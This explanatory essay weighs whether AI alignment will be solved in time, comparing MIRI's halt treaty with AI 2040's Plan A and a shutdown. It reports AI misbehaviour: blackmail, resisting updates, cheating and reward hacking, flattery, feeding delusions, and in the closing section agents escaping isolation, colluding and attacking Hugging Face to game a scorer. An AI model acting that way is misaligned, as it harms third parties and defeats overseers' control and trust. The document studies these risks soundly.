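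MIRI thinks alignment is probably hard, notes that experts disagree about how hard, and concludes that governments should prepare for a long halt. It doesn't claim to know that alignment will take decades. It thinks a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, so even fast progress would take years to meet them.

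This uncertainty is a reason to restrict research from the start. Governments can end a long halt early if alignment turns out to be easy, but they can't easily extend a short one if researchers have been publishing better methods in the meantime. After five years without restrictions, a permitted run would already be worth 243 times as much. Someone who thought there was only a 20% chance of needing a long halt might therefore still want the ban, even though it would hold back useful science for little benefit in the other 80% of cases.

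### Is a 10% risk enough?

Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act, so their case doesn't depend on alignment failure being likely. Nuclear regulators, among others, take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

This makes the case for a halt less dependent on the premise that alignment fails. The invented numbers used earlier were a 90% chance of catastrophe if alignment fails and a 1% chance if it doesn't. With those numbers, someone who gives alignment failure a 10% probability gets a total risk of about 10%, and could favour drastic action even while thinking developers will very probably solve alignment in time. Someone who puts alignment failure at 1% gets a total risk of about 2%, so the case still depends partly on the premise.

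The evidence for 10% is also mixed. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, and the rest put it lower. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Both figures include risks other than misalignment, and Amodei's isn't specific to extinction.

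Two ministers who both put the risk of extinction at 10% might want very different halts. Suppose the first thinks that alignment needs three more years of careful work and that the danger comes from companies rushing. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that developers will solve alignment on schedule, and a 10% chance that it will take thirty years and that building superintelligence sooner would be fatal. A three-year halt would remove most of the first minister's risk and almost none of the second's. To deal with the risk, the second minister would have to support a thirty-year halt while thinking it 90% likely to be unnecessary. Progress during the halt might at least show whether alignment would take that long.

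A long halt would also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, surrendering America's lead, burdening industry and risking the exposure of sensitive information. Some of these losses grow every year. Suppose a five-year halt would cut the risk from 10% to 4%, and fifteen more years would cut it only to 3%. The last fifteen years would remove just one percentage point, so the 10% figure can't justify them. One point may well be enough, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But that needs a separate argument, which depends on how much alignment research could achieve between the fifth year and the twentieth. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of halts of different lengths.

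The comparison with nuclear power is also limited because nuclear regulators usually let a reactor run under strict rules, while the treaty would stop large-scale training almost entirely. Scher and colleagues agree that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because nobody knows how to align it, so regulators could not write the rules. This exception again depends on the premise that no reliable alignment method exists. If one did, governments could require companies to use it, and a 10% risk might lead to licensing instead of a halt.

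### What remains if alignment is solved

Scher and colleagues say a halt would help to prevent misuse, mass unemployment and conflict between states even if developers solve alignment. But they call it the only acceptable protection against misalignment, and an effective tool against the other dangers, which they think humanity could probably survive. The case for using a halt against those other dangers therefore depends on how it compares with alternatives, such as better security or controls on who may use a model.

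Nielsen (2025) makes a more demanding argument in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wield it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking for help to make a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse if its developer wanted it to. But armies and open-source groups may want systems that refuse less, and removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent a few hundred dollars adapting an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

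Such people have existed. Leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions usually learn to control new technologies as problems arise, but he fears that AI will improve too quickly for this to work. In response to people who would rather invest in defences, Scher and colleagues argue that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to use than to stop, and that attackers may get a head start even where defenders eventually win.

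If Nielsen is right, governments shouldn't lift a halt just because researchers have solved alignment. They would also need some way to keep dangerous technologies from spreading, which could take longer. But Nielsen doesn't propose a halt himself. He recommends strengthening governance and defences outside the AI companies, and admits he can't see the whole route to success.

He also thinks that alignment research can make matters worse by speeding up AI. Training on human feedback, which Christiano helped to develop, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, and that success helped start the race to superintelligence. The draft treaty would restrict research that makes AI more capable while giving alignment researchers time to work, but officials would have to decide whether to allow a technique that improves both alignment and capabilities.

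In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd expects developers to succeed in making AI that follows its owners' orders, which is roughly the opposite of MIRI's premise. If many people then own systems that can improve themselves, each owner has to worry that another will tell a system to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd thinks that whoever attacks first would probably win, and that the worst people would attack first because decent ones would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

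One commenter objected that if the first to act wins so easily, a responsible group could act first and prevent anyone else from building such systems. Herd agreed that the same abilities would make this possible but feared that decent people would put off acting until doing so had become much bloodier. He thinks a handful of systems under a few governments might coexist for a while, much as nine nuclear powers have.

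Herd hopes that the first people to control a superhuman AI will declare a global moratorium and use the AI to enforce it. His moratorium would begin after somebody had built the kind of system that MIRI wants to prevent. The proposals differ because they make different assumptions about whether the AI would follow orders. An AI that does could help enforce a moratorium, but nobody could rely on a misaligned one to do so.

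These arguments come close to a proof by cases, in which the same conclusion follows whether or not alignment fails. But that conclusion is narrower than MIRI's treaty. In both cases governments would want the off switch, meaning the ability to locate chips, protect powerful models from theft and shut down a dangerous project. A decades-long ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is much easier to justify if alignment fails, because if it succeeds, governments might prefer to let a few closely supervised projects continue. Barnett and Scher mainly ask for the narrower step, preserving humanity's option to halt, which they say doesn't require everyone to agree about the risks.

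### Could AI do the alignment research?

Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do alignment research much faster than people. OpenAI had a team working towards this but later disbanded it, and Anthropic still has one. Scher and colleagues accept that this approach might work if companies had a detailed plan and were far more careful than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

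One of their reasons, which resembles the reply in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is that early systems might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones would increase the danger. The other is that early systems might themselves be misaligned, so people would have to get useful work out of AIs that weren't trying to help. Neither reason is conclusive, but researchers have begun to test the idea on real systems.

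The objection is mainly about the length of the halt. If AI could do thirty years of alignment research in two, a two-year halt might be enough, and governments probably wouldn't need the ban on other research. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, so alignment researchers could use those, but it would stop anyone from training larger ones to do the research better.

### Would a halt help authoritarian governments?

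Under the treaty, governments would track chips and monitor training and researchers. An authoritarian government could misuse all of these powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the current path is far more dangerous. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They think that joint international control, narrow legal powers and openness would reduce the treaty's risk of abuse.

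Their comparison depends on alignment succeeding. Nobody could use a misaligned superintelligence to rule the world, because it wouldn't do what they wanted. If the chance of misalignment is 90%, a dictator could control an aligned superintelligence in at most 10% of cases on the current path, but a government could abuse its treaty powers whether or not alignment would have succeeded. Weaker AI could still help a dictator before anyone built a superintelligence. But the more confident people are that alignment will fail, the less they can rely on this comparison, and the more their case for the treaty depends on preventing extinction.

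MIRI's own assessments of lock-in risk also differ. Barnett and Scher rated the halt the same as Light-Touch, the trajectory closest to the present. A year later, MIRI described the risk as relatively low if countries build the off switch together, and more severe if one country imposes a halt after winning the race.

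## AI 2040: comparing plans under different premises

MIRI's treaty would stop the development of more capable AI until researchers know how to align it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments make a similar agreement but use it to slow AI development rather than stop it. The scenario also sketches four other plans, including a shutdown, so readers can ask how hard alignment would have to be for a shutdown to be the better choice.

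Plan A is the AI Futures Project's recommendation for delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, doesn't expect anyone to have solved alignment by 2030 if the race continues, but in the scenario, the superintelligence built in 2040 is aligned. So the premise that alignment won't be solved in time holds if governments do nothing, and the plan is meant to make it false.

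### Five plans

In the scenario, AI still needs human managers in 2028, but it has become the main issue in the American presidential election. The president then has to choose what to do about it. Kokotajlo described the options in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

| Plan | What the American government does | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
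| D ("default") | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can | Race |
| C ("burn the lead") | Adds safeguards that cost no more than America's lead of a few months | Race |
| B | Adds similar safeguards and tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage | Race and conflict |
| A | Keeps developing AI slowly and publicly | Verified agreement |
| S ("shut it all down") | Stops frontier development | Agreement |

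In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the American and Chinese governments negotiate but fail to agree, because America won't let China check whether America is complying.

Plan C can prevent a loss of control only if alignment takes a few months, as it does in the better ending of AI 2027. Kokotajlo doesn't believe it will be that quick, and told 80,000 Hours that "most things take more than three months". He doubts that humans alone could solve alignment even in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could do it in a few years.

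### How Plan A works

Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario but isn't a co-author, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It works roughly like this:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The writers estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
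3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which each side's inspectors can enter.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train better AI under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they are very sure the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as launching nuclear weapons. The AIs then build superintelligence.

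This pace is slow only compared with the alternative. The economy sometimes doubles in a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Larsen, who also works on the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

AI 2040 would require companies to publish how they train their models, whereas MIRI would restrict much of the research into training methods. The AI Futures Project expects publication to help safety researchers, expose dangerous practices or hidden biases, and make companies less willing to pay for discoveries that their rivals can copy.

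The two countries keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed, the race could resume at a faster pace than before. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the other's new computing power. The new data centres could have kill switches that the rival controls, or they could be in third countries. America might build in Mongolia, where China could destroy the chips without attacking American territory, and China might build in Canada.

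Plan A also doesn't require the expert-level AIs of the mid-2030s to be aligned. Their data centres have such slow outside connections that it would take decades to copy a model out, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do. The pause could continue if alignment took longer than expected, but it would have to be permanent if alignment were impossible, which would make Plan A much more like a shutdown.

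Some readers doubt that this containment would work. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement found it hard to believe that humans could still choose whether to hand over power after ten years with millions of human-level AIs. One reply was that if containment failed at that level, governments would need to pause at a lower level. That is sensible, but they would have to notice the failure first. Another precaution is to offer misaligned AIs deals in return for cooperation. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, asks why anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep their word, when people in the scenario can't reliably detect AI lies until 2037.

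### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project explained why it wanted to present its recommendations as a story. In the method it calls scenario scrutiny, people write a story in which their policy works, and keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. Equilibrium means that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor ignores an obvious opportunity, the writer has to explain why.

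Writing a proposal out as a story can reveal that it has little content. A person who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may find that they don't know who would do what. The exercise can also expose a bad analogy, such as the idea that governments can respond to AI by retraining workers, as they did with earlier kinds of automation. If AI can do all office work, the writer has to say which jobs people would retrain for and how soon robots would take those too.

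Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI. AI 2040 quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks, "Then what?" With a year's lead, America could try to cripple China's AI projects by hacking, sell China access to American AI, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Supporters of the race who haven't chosen one of these options can't say what winning would achieve.

Other proposals work only if people ignore their own interests. Countries that sign an AI treaty were racing before they signed it, so some will probably look for ways to cheat. Readers can test a scenario for this sort of optimism by asking what happens if alignment is much harder than the writer expects, or if the head of an AI company secretly wants to be a dictator.

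A policy can also miss the main problem. If Congress had made AI companies liable for the harm they cause in AI 2027, that might have kept some risky products from reaching the public, but it wouldn't have helped OpenBrain decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with a Chinese rival two months behind. The AI Futures Project accepts that this example depends on its view of the future. Someone who worries mostly about criminals misusing AI could reasonably favour liability, and a modest policy doesn't have to solve every problem.

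The project's best example is a gap the writers found in their own draft, where a planned pause depended on verification technology that mostly didn't exist yet. The pause had to come before either country had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, so they put the crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story. They called it "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Their priorities for the present changed too. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to get ready, so a government that started only once the crisis came might not have it in time. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars, and monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

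The missing technology was a real gap whether or not alignment will fail, like the slow algorithm in Klein's premortem. This is a good defence of conditional planning. AI 2040 assumed that a race would be dangerous and that the two governments would want a deal. Working out the details exposed a gap that people who reject both assumptions can check, though the gap isn't evidence for either assumption.

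The project concedes that the method has costs:

- A scenario follows one path and doesn't show which details are important or which ones the writers are confident about, so readers may argue about trivia.
- It takes longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for a busy official.
- Writers may become more confident after working out a story in detail, even though they are still confused about parts they skipped over.
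- They may also become too attached to one future, which the project thinks is perhaps the biggest risk.

The AI Futures Project recommends outside reviewers and several scenarios with different starting points. To explain why a plausible story isn't enough to justify a policy, it compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The client is right to demand a blueprint, but wouldn't hire a builder just for having one.

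### Testing Plan A in the same way

*AI 2040* applies the question about incentives to every country except America. Other countries pursue their own interests, including by trying to thwart American policy, but America is wise "by narrative fiat", as Alexander puts it. This is reasonable because a plan addressed to the American government has to show what would happen if the government followed it, but it means the scenario can't show that the government would follow it. *AI 2040* puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at only 5–20%. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi quotes Kokotajlo's answer that it is still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably won't listen.

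A reader of the 2025 post objected that leaders such as Trump often act on ego or whim, so asking about their incentives is misleading. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog said that a plan could reasonably depend on a president acting irrationally, as long as its writers argued that he would do so in the way the plan required. Another reader thought the project had overlooked a simpler option for an American president. If voters fear AI and dislike the companies that make it, the government might just take over the companies.

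AI 2040 does not assume that China will act wisely, so China's agreement needs a better explanation. Alexander says China's leaders would share some of America's fears and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. A commenter objected that this treats China as a single actor, when Plan A might make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, who would decide whether to sign. Another commenter answered that those leaders could lose their power or their lives if America built superintelligence first. That gives them a strong incentive to sign only if they believe it, and the same commenter thought they still saw AI as just another important economic and military technology.

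Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too.

China might also sign the deal and cheat. In one version of the story, the project puts the chance that a secret Chinese programme stays hidden and wins at less than 10%, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would gain from slowing America down even if its secret programme failed. If that is right, a small chance of winning wouldn't deter China. Bayesian Investor hopes that powerful AI will eventually help enforce promises between rival countries, but expects it to be bad at this in the early years, when the deal would need it.

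One commenter tested the rules on research with a short scenario. An Indian company publishes a method for making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the new model is also smarter, and that the paper leaves out important details. The American regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because a data centre in the ocean is harming fish. By the time the regulator has spoken to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies seem to have copied the method. A month later there are signs that the method makes models more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a conference about the fish and a war in the Middle East.

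The commenter concluded that rules of this kind could slow research by a factor of two at most, and would rather control chips and factories, which are physical objects. This story shows where Plan A needs more detail, but it is as invented as the plan itself, so it isn't evidence that regulators would be so slow. According to another commenter, one of Plan A's writers has accepted that most of the slowdown in research has to come from regulators, because making companies publish their discoveries won't be enough.

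### Why some readers prefer a shutdown

AI 2040 says the main problem with Plan S is that the agreement will probably break down eventually. Alexander points out that the nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a shutdown collapses before researchers have made much progress on alignment, the race starts again.

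Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours two further reasons for preferring Plan A. A shutdown would delay the benefits of AI, and secret projects are a danger. The writers assume that a secret project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, compared with about 200 million in existence at the start of 2029. The open projects can stay ahead of it under Plan A, but they stop advancing under Plan S, and the secret project might eventually build something dangerous.

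Several commenters preferred a shutdown anyway, and some said this was because they expected alignment to be very hard. One put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 98% if the leading companies continued much as they have so far. This commenter wanted a ban on new models and thought that closely monitoring the companies as they continued would help little. One of the scenario's writers called this reasonable and said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

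Another commenter told the writers that their underlying disagreement was probably that "I think alignment is way harder than you do". The commenter said that, for all anyone knew, people today might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. They wanted to use a long shutdown to make people more intelligent, perhaps by 45 IQ points on average, and then let those people decide what to do about AI.

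A writer of the scenario replied that such a change would take at least 40 years, and probably much longer, because most people would have to accept the technology. He also doubted that cleverer people would be more careful, since many of those racing to build superintelligence are already very clever. If people couldn't do much with the extra time a shutdown gave them, a shutdown would be less attractive even to someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard.

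There are reasons to prefer Plan S besides expecting alignment to be hard. The commenter who wrote about the fish wanted the shutdown to include destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. Rebuilding all this might take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would be much less dangerous. Meanwhile, the world might become more peaceful over the next century, by as much as Europe has since 1926. A writer replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips could become very powerful if most other chips had been destroyed. The commenter thought that spies would probably find the project, and that most of its chips would wear out in about five years.

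### What the choice depends on

Say that alignment is tractable if researchers could solve it in about a decade with help from human-level AI, and hard if it would take much longer. Here are some invented chances that each plan would avoid a catastrophe if governments adopted it:

| | If alignment is tractable | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Plan S | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Plan A does well if a decade of research is enough and badly if it isn't. The numbers for Plan S are closer together because its success depends more on whether the agreement lasts. If *p* is the probability that alignment is tractable, the overall chances are

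Plan A: 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

Plan S: 0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.1*p*

Plan A is better only if *p* is more than 0.6:

| Probability that alignment is tractable | Plan A succeeds | Plan S succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 54% |
| 60% | 56% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 58% |

The break-even point is above 50% because choosing Plan A when alignment is hard lowers the chance of success by 0.3, while choosing Plan S when alignment is tractable lowers it by only 0.2.

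Two people who agree on all four numbers in the first table can therefore support different plans if one thinks alignment is 80% likely to be tractable and the other thinks it is 40% likely. Scenarios can help them fill in that table. For example, the stories about spies and destroyed factories are about how long a shutdown could last. But *AI 2040* can't help them estimate how likely alignment is to be tractable, because it assumes that people solve alignment by 2040.

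The project's crisis exercises have the same limitation. The project has run about a hundred, most starting a few months before AI can automate AI research, and about ten starting from an informal agreement on something like Plan A. In the exercises that begin with a race, the AIs usually end up able to take over if they are misaligned. The person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned. In one game, the AIs of several companies warned that they probably couldn't align their successors, and the players running the companies told them to go faster. That may be evidence of how people behave in a race, but it isn't evidence of whether real AIs could align their successors.

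Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. That estimate reflects his view of how hard alignment is, so someone who thinks alignment is much harder shouldn't adopt it unchanged. It also implies about an 85% chance of success, which is higher than Plan A's chance in either column of the invented table.

### What if the agreement breaks down?

The best-known objection to Plan A, from the researcher Tom Davidson, is that it makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. If countries hold back research but keep building data centres, they will have much more computing power when the agreement ends than when it began. According to Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 81*, Davidson argues that the resulting sprint would be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Kokotajlo accepts that without a way to destroy the new chips, countries could resume the race with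 ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

Plan A calls for destroying the new chips, but somebody has to decide to do it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours how this could fail. America announces that it has solved alignment and is going ahead. Other governments aren't sure, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck the world economy over a danger that may not exist, so they do nothing. This is most likely to happen if alignment looks solved but isn't. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it was too late to act.

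Davidson would do the reverse and let companies improve their methods while limiting new data centres. If the agreement broke down, the companies would have to build more data centres before they could go much faster. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with a plan like this, but he preferred his own for several reasons. A better method, unlike a chip, can't be destroyed once it exists. Current safety techniques are also more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of existing ones. And a safe design might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one, which would be much easier to provide with more data centres.

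Plan S could have the same weakness as Plan A. One commenter noticed that the scenario's version of Plan S seems to let chipmakers expand and to let them improve their products. If they did so for several decades, the end of a shutdown could be even more dangerous than the end of Plan A.

Changing the invented numbers shows how much these disputes matter. In the second row below, a shutdown collapses more easily than in the original table. In the third, Davidson is right about the danger of extra computing power:

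| | Plan A: tractable, hard | Plan S: tractable, hard | Plan A is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5 | 60% |
| Shutdown less durable | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.45, 0.35 | 30% |
| Plan A's collapse more dangerous | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.5 | 80% |

Someone who thinks alignment is 50% likely to be tractable should choose Plan S in the first and third rows but Plan A in the second. So two people who agree about alignment can still choose different plans because they disagree about treaties.

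All these numbers apply only if governments adopt the plan, so anyone choosing which plan to campaign for also has to consider how likely adoption is. Kokotajlo guesses that Plan A is more feasible and more stable than a shutdown, and says he might switch to something like Plan S if that proved wrong. Suppose alignment is 80% likely to be tractable and the chance of avoiding catastrophe with neither plan is 30%, another invented figure. Plan A would then raise that chance by 38 percentage points and Plan S by 28. If a campaign for Plan A had a 10% chance of success and one for Plan S had 15%, the campaign for Plan S would do slightly more good, adding 4.2 points on average compared with 3.8.

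### If AI progress stalls

Both plans assume that superintelligence is close. Semafor reports that some people who want faster AI development deny that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A reader could also doubt that anyone will build it soon. A critic cited by Aventine thinks a slowdown is hard to justify while AI does so much better on tests than in ordinary workplaces. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wished the writers had thought more about a world in which AI stops getting much better at improving itself. Alexander admits that he is wrong about everything if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

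If progress stalled, neither plan would be needed to prevent a disaster, so the better plan would be the one that interfered less with AI development. Plan A would impose inspections and make companies reveal their methods, but its limits on capabilities would do little harm if companies rarely reached them. Plan S would stop frontier development altogether. A reader who thinks progress will probably stall therefore has some reason to prefer Plan A to Plan S, even if they expect alignment to be hard.

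## Evidence about the premise from outside the scenarios

We can't learn from any of these scenarios how likely developers are to solve alignment in time. For that, we have to check whether real AI systems behave as we would expect if alignment were going to fail or if it were going to succeed. This works only if the two expectations differ, and some critics say the best-known pessimists never state what they expect.

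### The charge that no observation could count

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) bring this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's halt proposals.) The theory behind Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that training gives AI systems strange goals nobody intended. Barnett and his colleagues want this theory to predict something about the weaker systems people already use; they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. If the theory predicts only what a superintelligence would do, they argue, no test can refute it.

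Barnett and colleagues think everyday experience already counts against the theory. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train these systems to sound friendly, so they would sound friendly whatever their goals were. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but it would be silly to think so without some specific sign of a plot.

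The comparison is only partly fair. We trust the coworker because many people have baked for their offices and hardly any have poisoned anyone, and we have no such record for superintelligent AI. But the comparison does show that we shouldn't think an AI is pretending just because it could be.

A reader replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum said that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That may be so, and a theory isn't false because it is hard to test. But if a theory and its rival predict the same behaviour from weak systems, observing that behaviour can't support either one. People who expect alignment to succeed have this problem too, since both sides expect today's chatbots to be mostly helpful and sometimes go wrong.

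The charge is therefore most serious for anyone who is nearly certain. If MIRI's estimate is as high as Alexander guessed, it needs strong support, while someone who says 30% is mostly admitting that they don't know.

### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some observations. On the book's website, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six:

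1. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, attempted blackmail and tried to write malware that would spread by itself.
2. In a test scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person to avoid an update, or at least acted as if they were.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks.
4. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
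5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots fed some users' delusions, and press reports linked this to psychosis and suicide.

They say we would expect this if AI systems had "alien drives" that usually, but not always, lead to helpful behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

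S.K., who annotated their essay on the forum LessWrong, offers stranger examples. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it online. Grok called itself Hitler, apparently because of an instruction that only told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Hardly anyone would respond to that instruction in that way. According to the book's website, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats.

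The premise depends on whether developers can get the behaviour they intend, and they presumably intended none of the six. Whether the drives are human or alien matters less. Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called that question a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. S.K. similarly argues that if AI systems had human drives, aligning them might be no easier than stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism.

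The cases in which chatbots encouraged delusions are probably the most useful to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A chatbot will readily say that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, and then do it. That suggests teaching a model what people want isn't enough to make it act accordingly. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a model six hours into a conversation may instead have trouble using what it knows. That would be a lack of ability, which better models might overcome.

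Neither side deserves much credit for predicting the cheating. A third reader on the forum pointed to a 1998 paper about a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The program was rewarded for riding towards a goal and not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles. Researchers now call this reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Barnett and colleagues expect it to remain a problem in future systems. Because both sides expect models to cheat, an example of cheating doesn't favour either.

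Carlsmith makes a different complaint in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He thinks people who worry about alignment often treat a chatbot's bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in such situations as a sign that it is easy. He also says that when AI systems have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task. He hadn't yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for the sake of a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

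### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

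OpenAI let three outside investigators work in its offices for six days, and they published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to cheat on the test but expected the scorer to detect it and disqualify them. OpenAI says its version of the scorer didn't check for that kind of cheating, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

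If the premise is only that a particular system is misaligned, the incident leaves little to dispute, since OpenAI didn't intend the attack and itself calls the models' actions misaligned. Whether developers will solve alignment before somebody could build superintelligence is a much broader question, and each side can find support in the incident.

Pessimists can start with how the behaviour arose. Cotra argued in 2022 that training would favour models that work out what earns reward and ignore what their trainers meant, and these agents spent days trying to work out how the scorer would judge them. OpenAI found that models probed forbidden parts of its systems increasingly often during one training run, and that the training had reinforced this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect" case of an AI pursuing success at its tasks in unintended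 ways.

The agents also cooperated. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Cotra as saying that they often wanted to help each other even when it did nothing for their own tasks. She found the incident far more severe than she had expected and said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls it a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. The cooperation also bears on an auxiliary premise, since Collier had asked why separate copies of Sable would work together. Here hundreds of separate agents did, though most of them ran on the same model.

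Optimists can answer that OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards it gives its customers. OpenAI later found its normal ChatGPT setup could make such break-ins over 100 times less likely. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The monitors can do this because they read the agents' written reasoning, and AI 2027 says readable reasoning would make misalignment much easier to notice. Some agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

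The causes also look fairly ordinary. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A developer can reward models for stopping when a task seems impossible, and OpenAI says it is now doing so.

OpenAI's figures about its safeguards call for some caution, because its staff calculated them after the attack, when they knew what to look for, and the outside investigators didn't assess the safeguards. An internal team had also noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the board. This is better evidence about whether people would notice a danger in time than about whether anyone can align AI. Most of the disaster scenarios also need to assume that people wouldn't notice in time.

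The attack is also a difficult case for the "bounded misalignment" that the Windows on Theory essay describes, in which a model's failures are usually related to its task. Most of these agents were trying to pass their test, but OpenAI says some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. Even the agents that stuck to the test did real damage to another company, so a failure related to the task need not be small.

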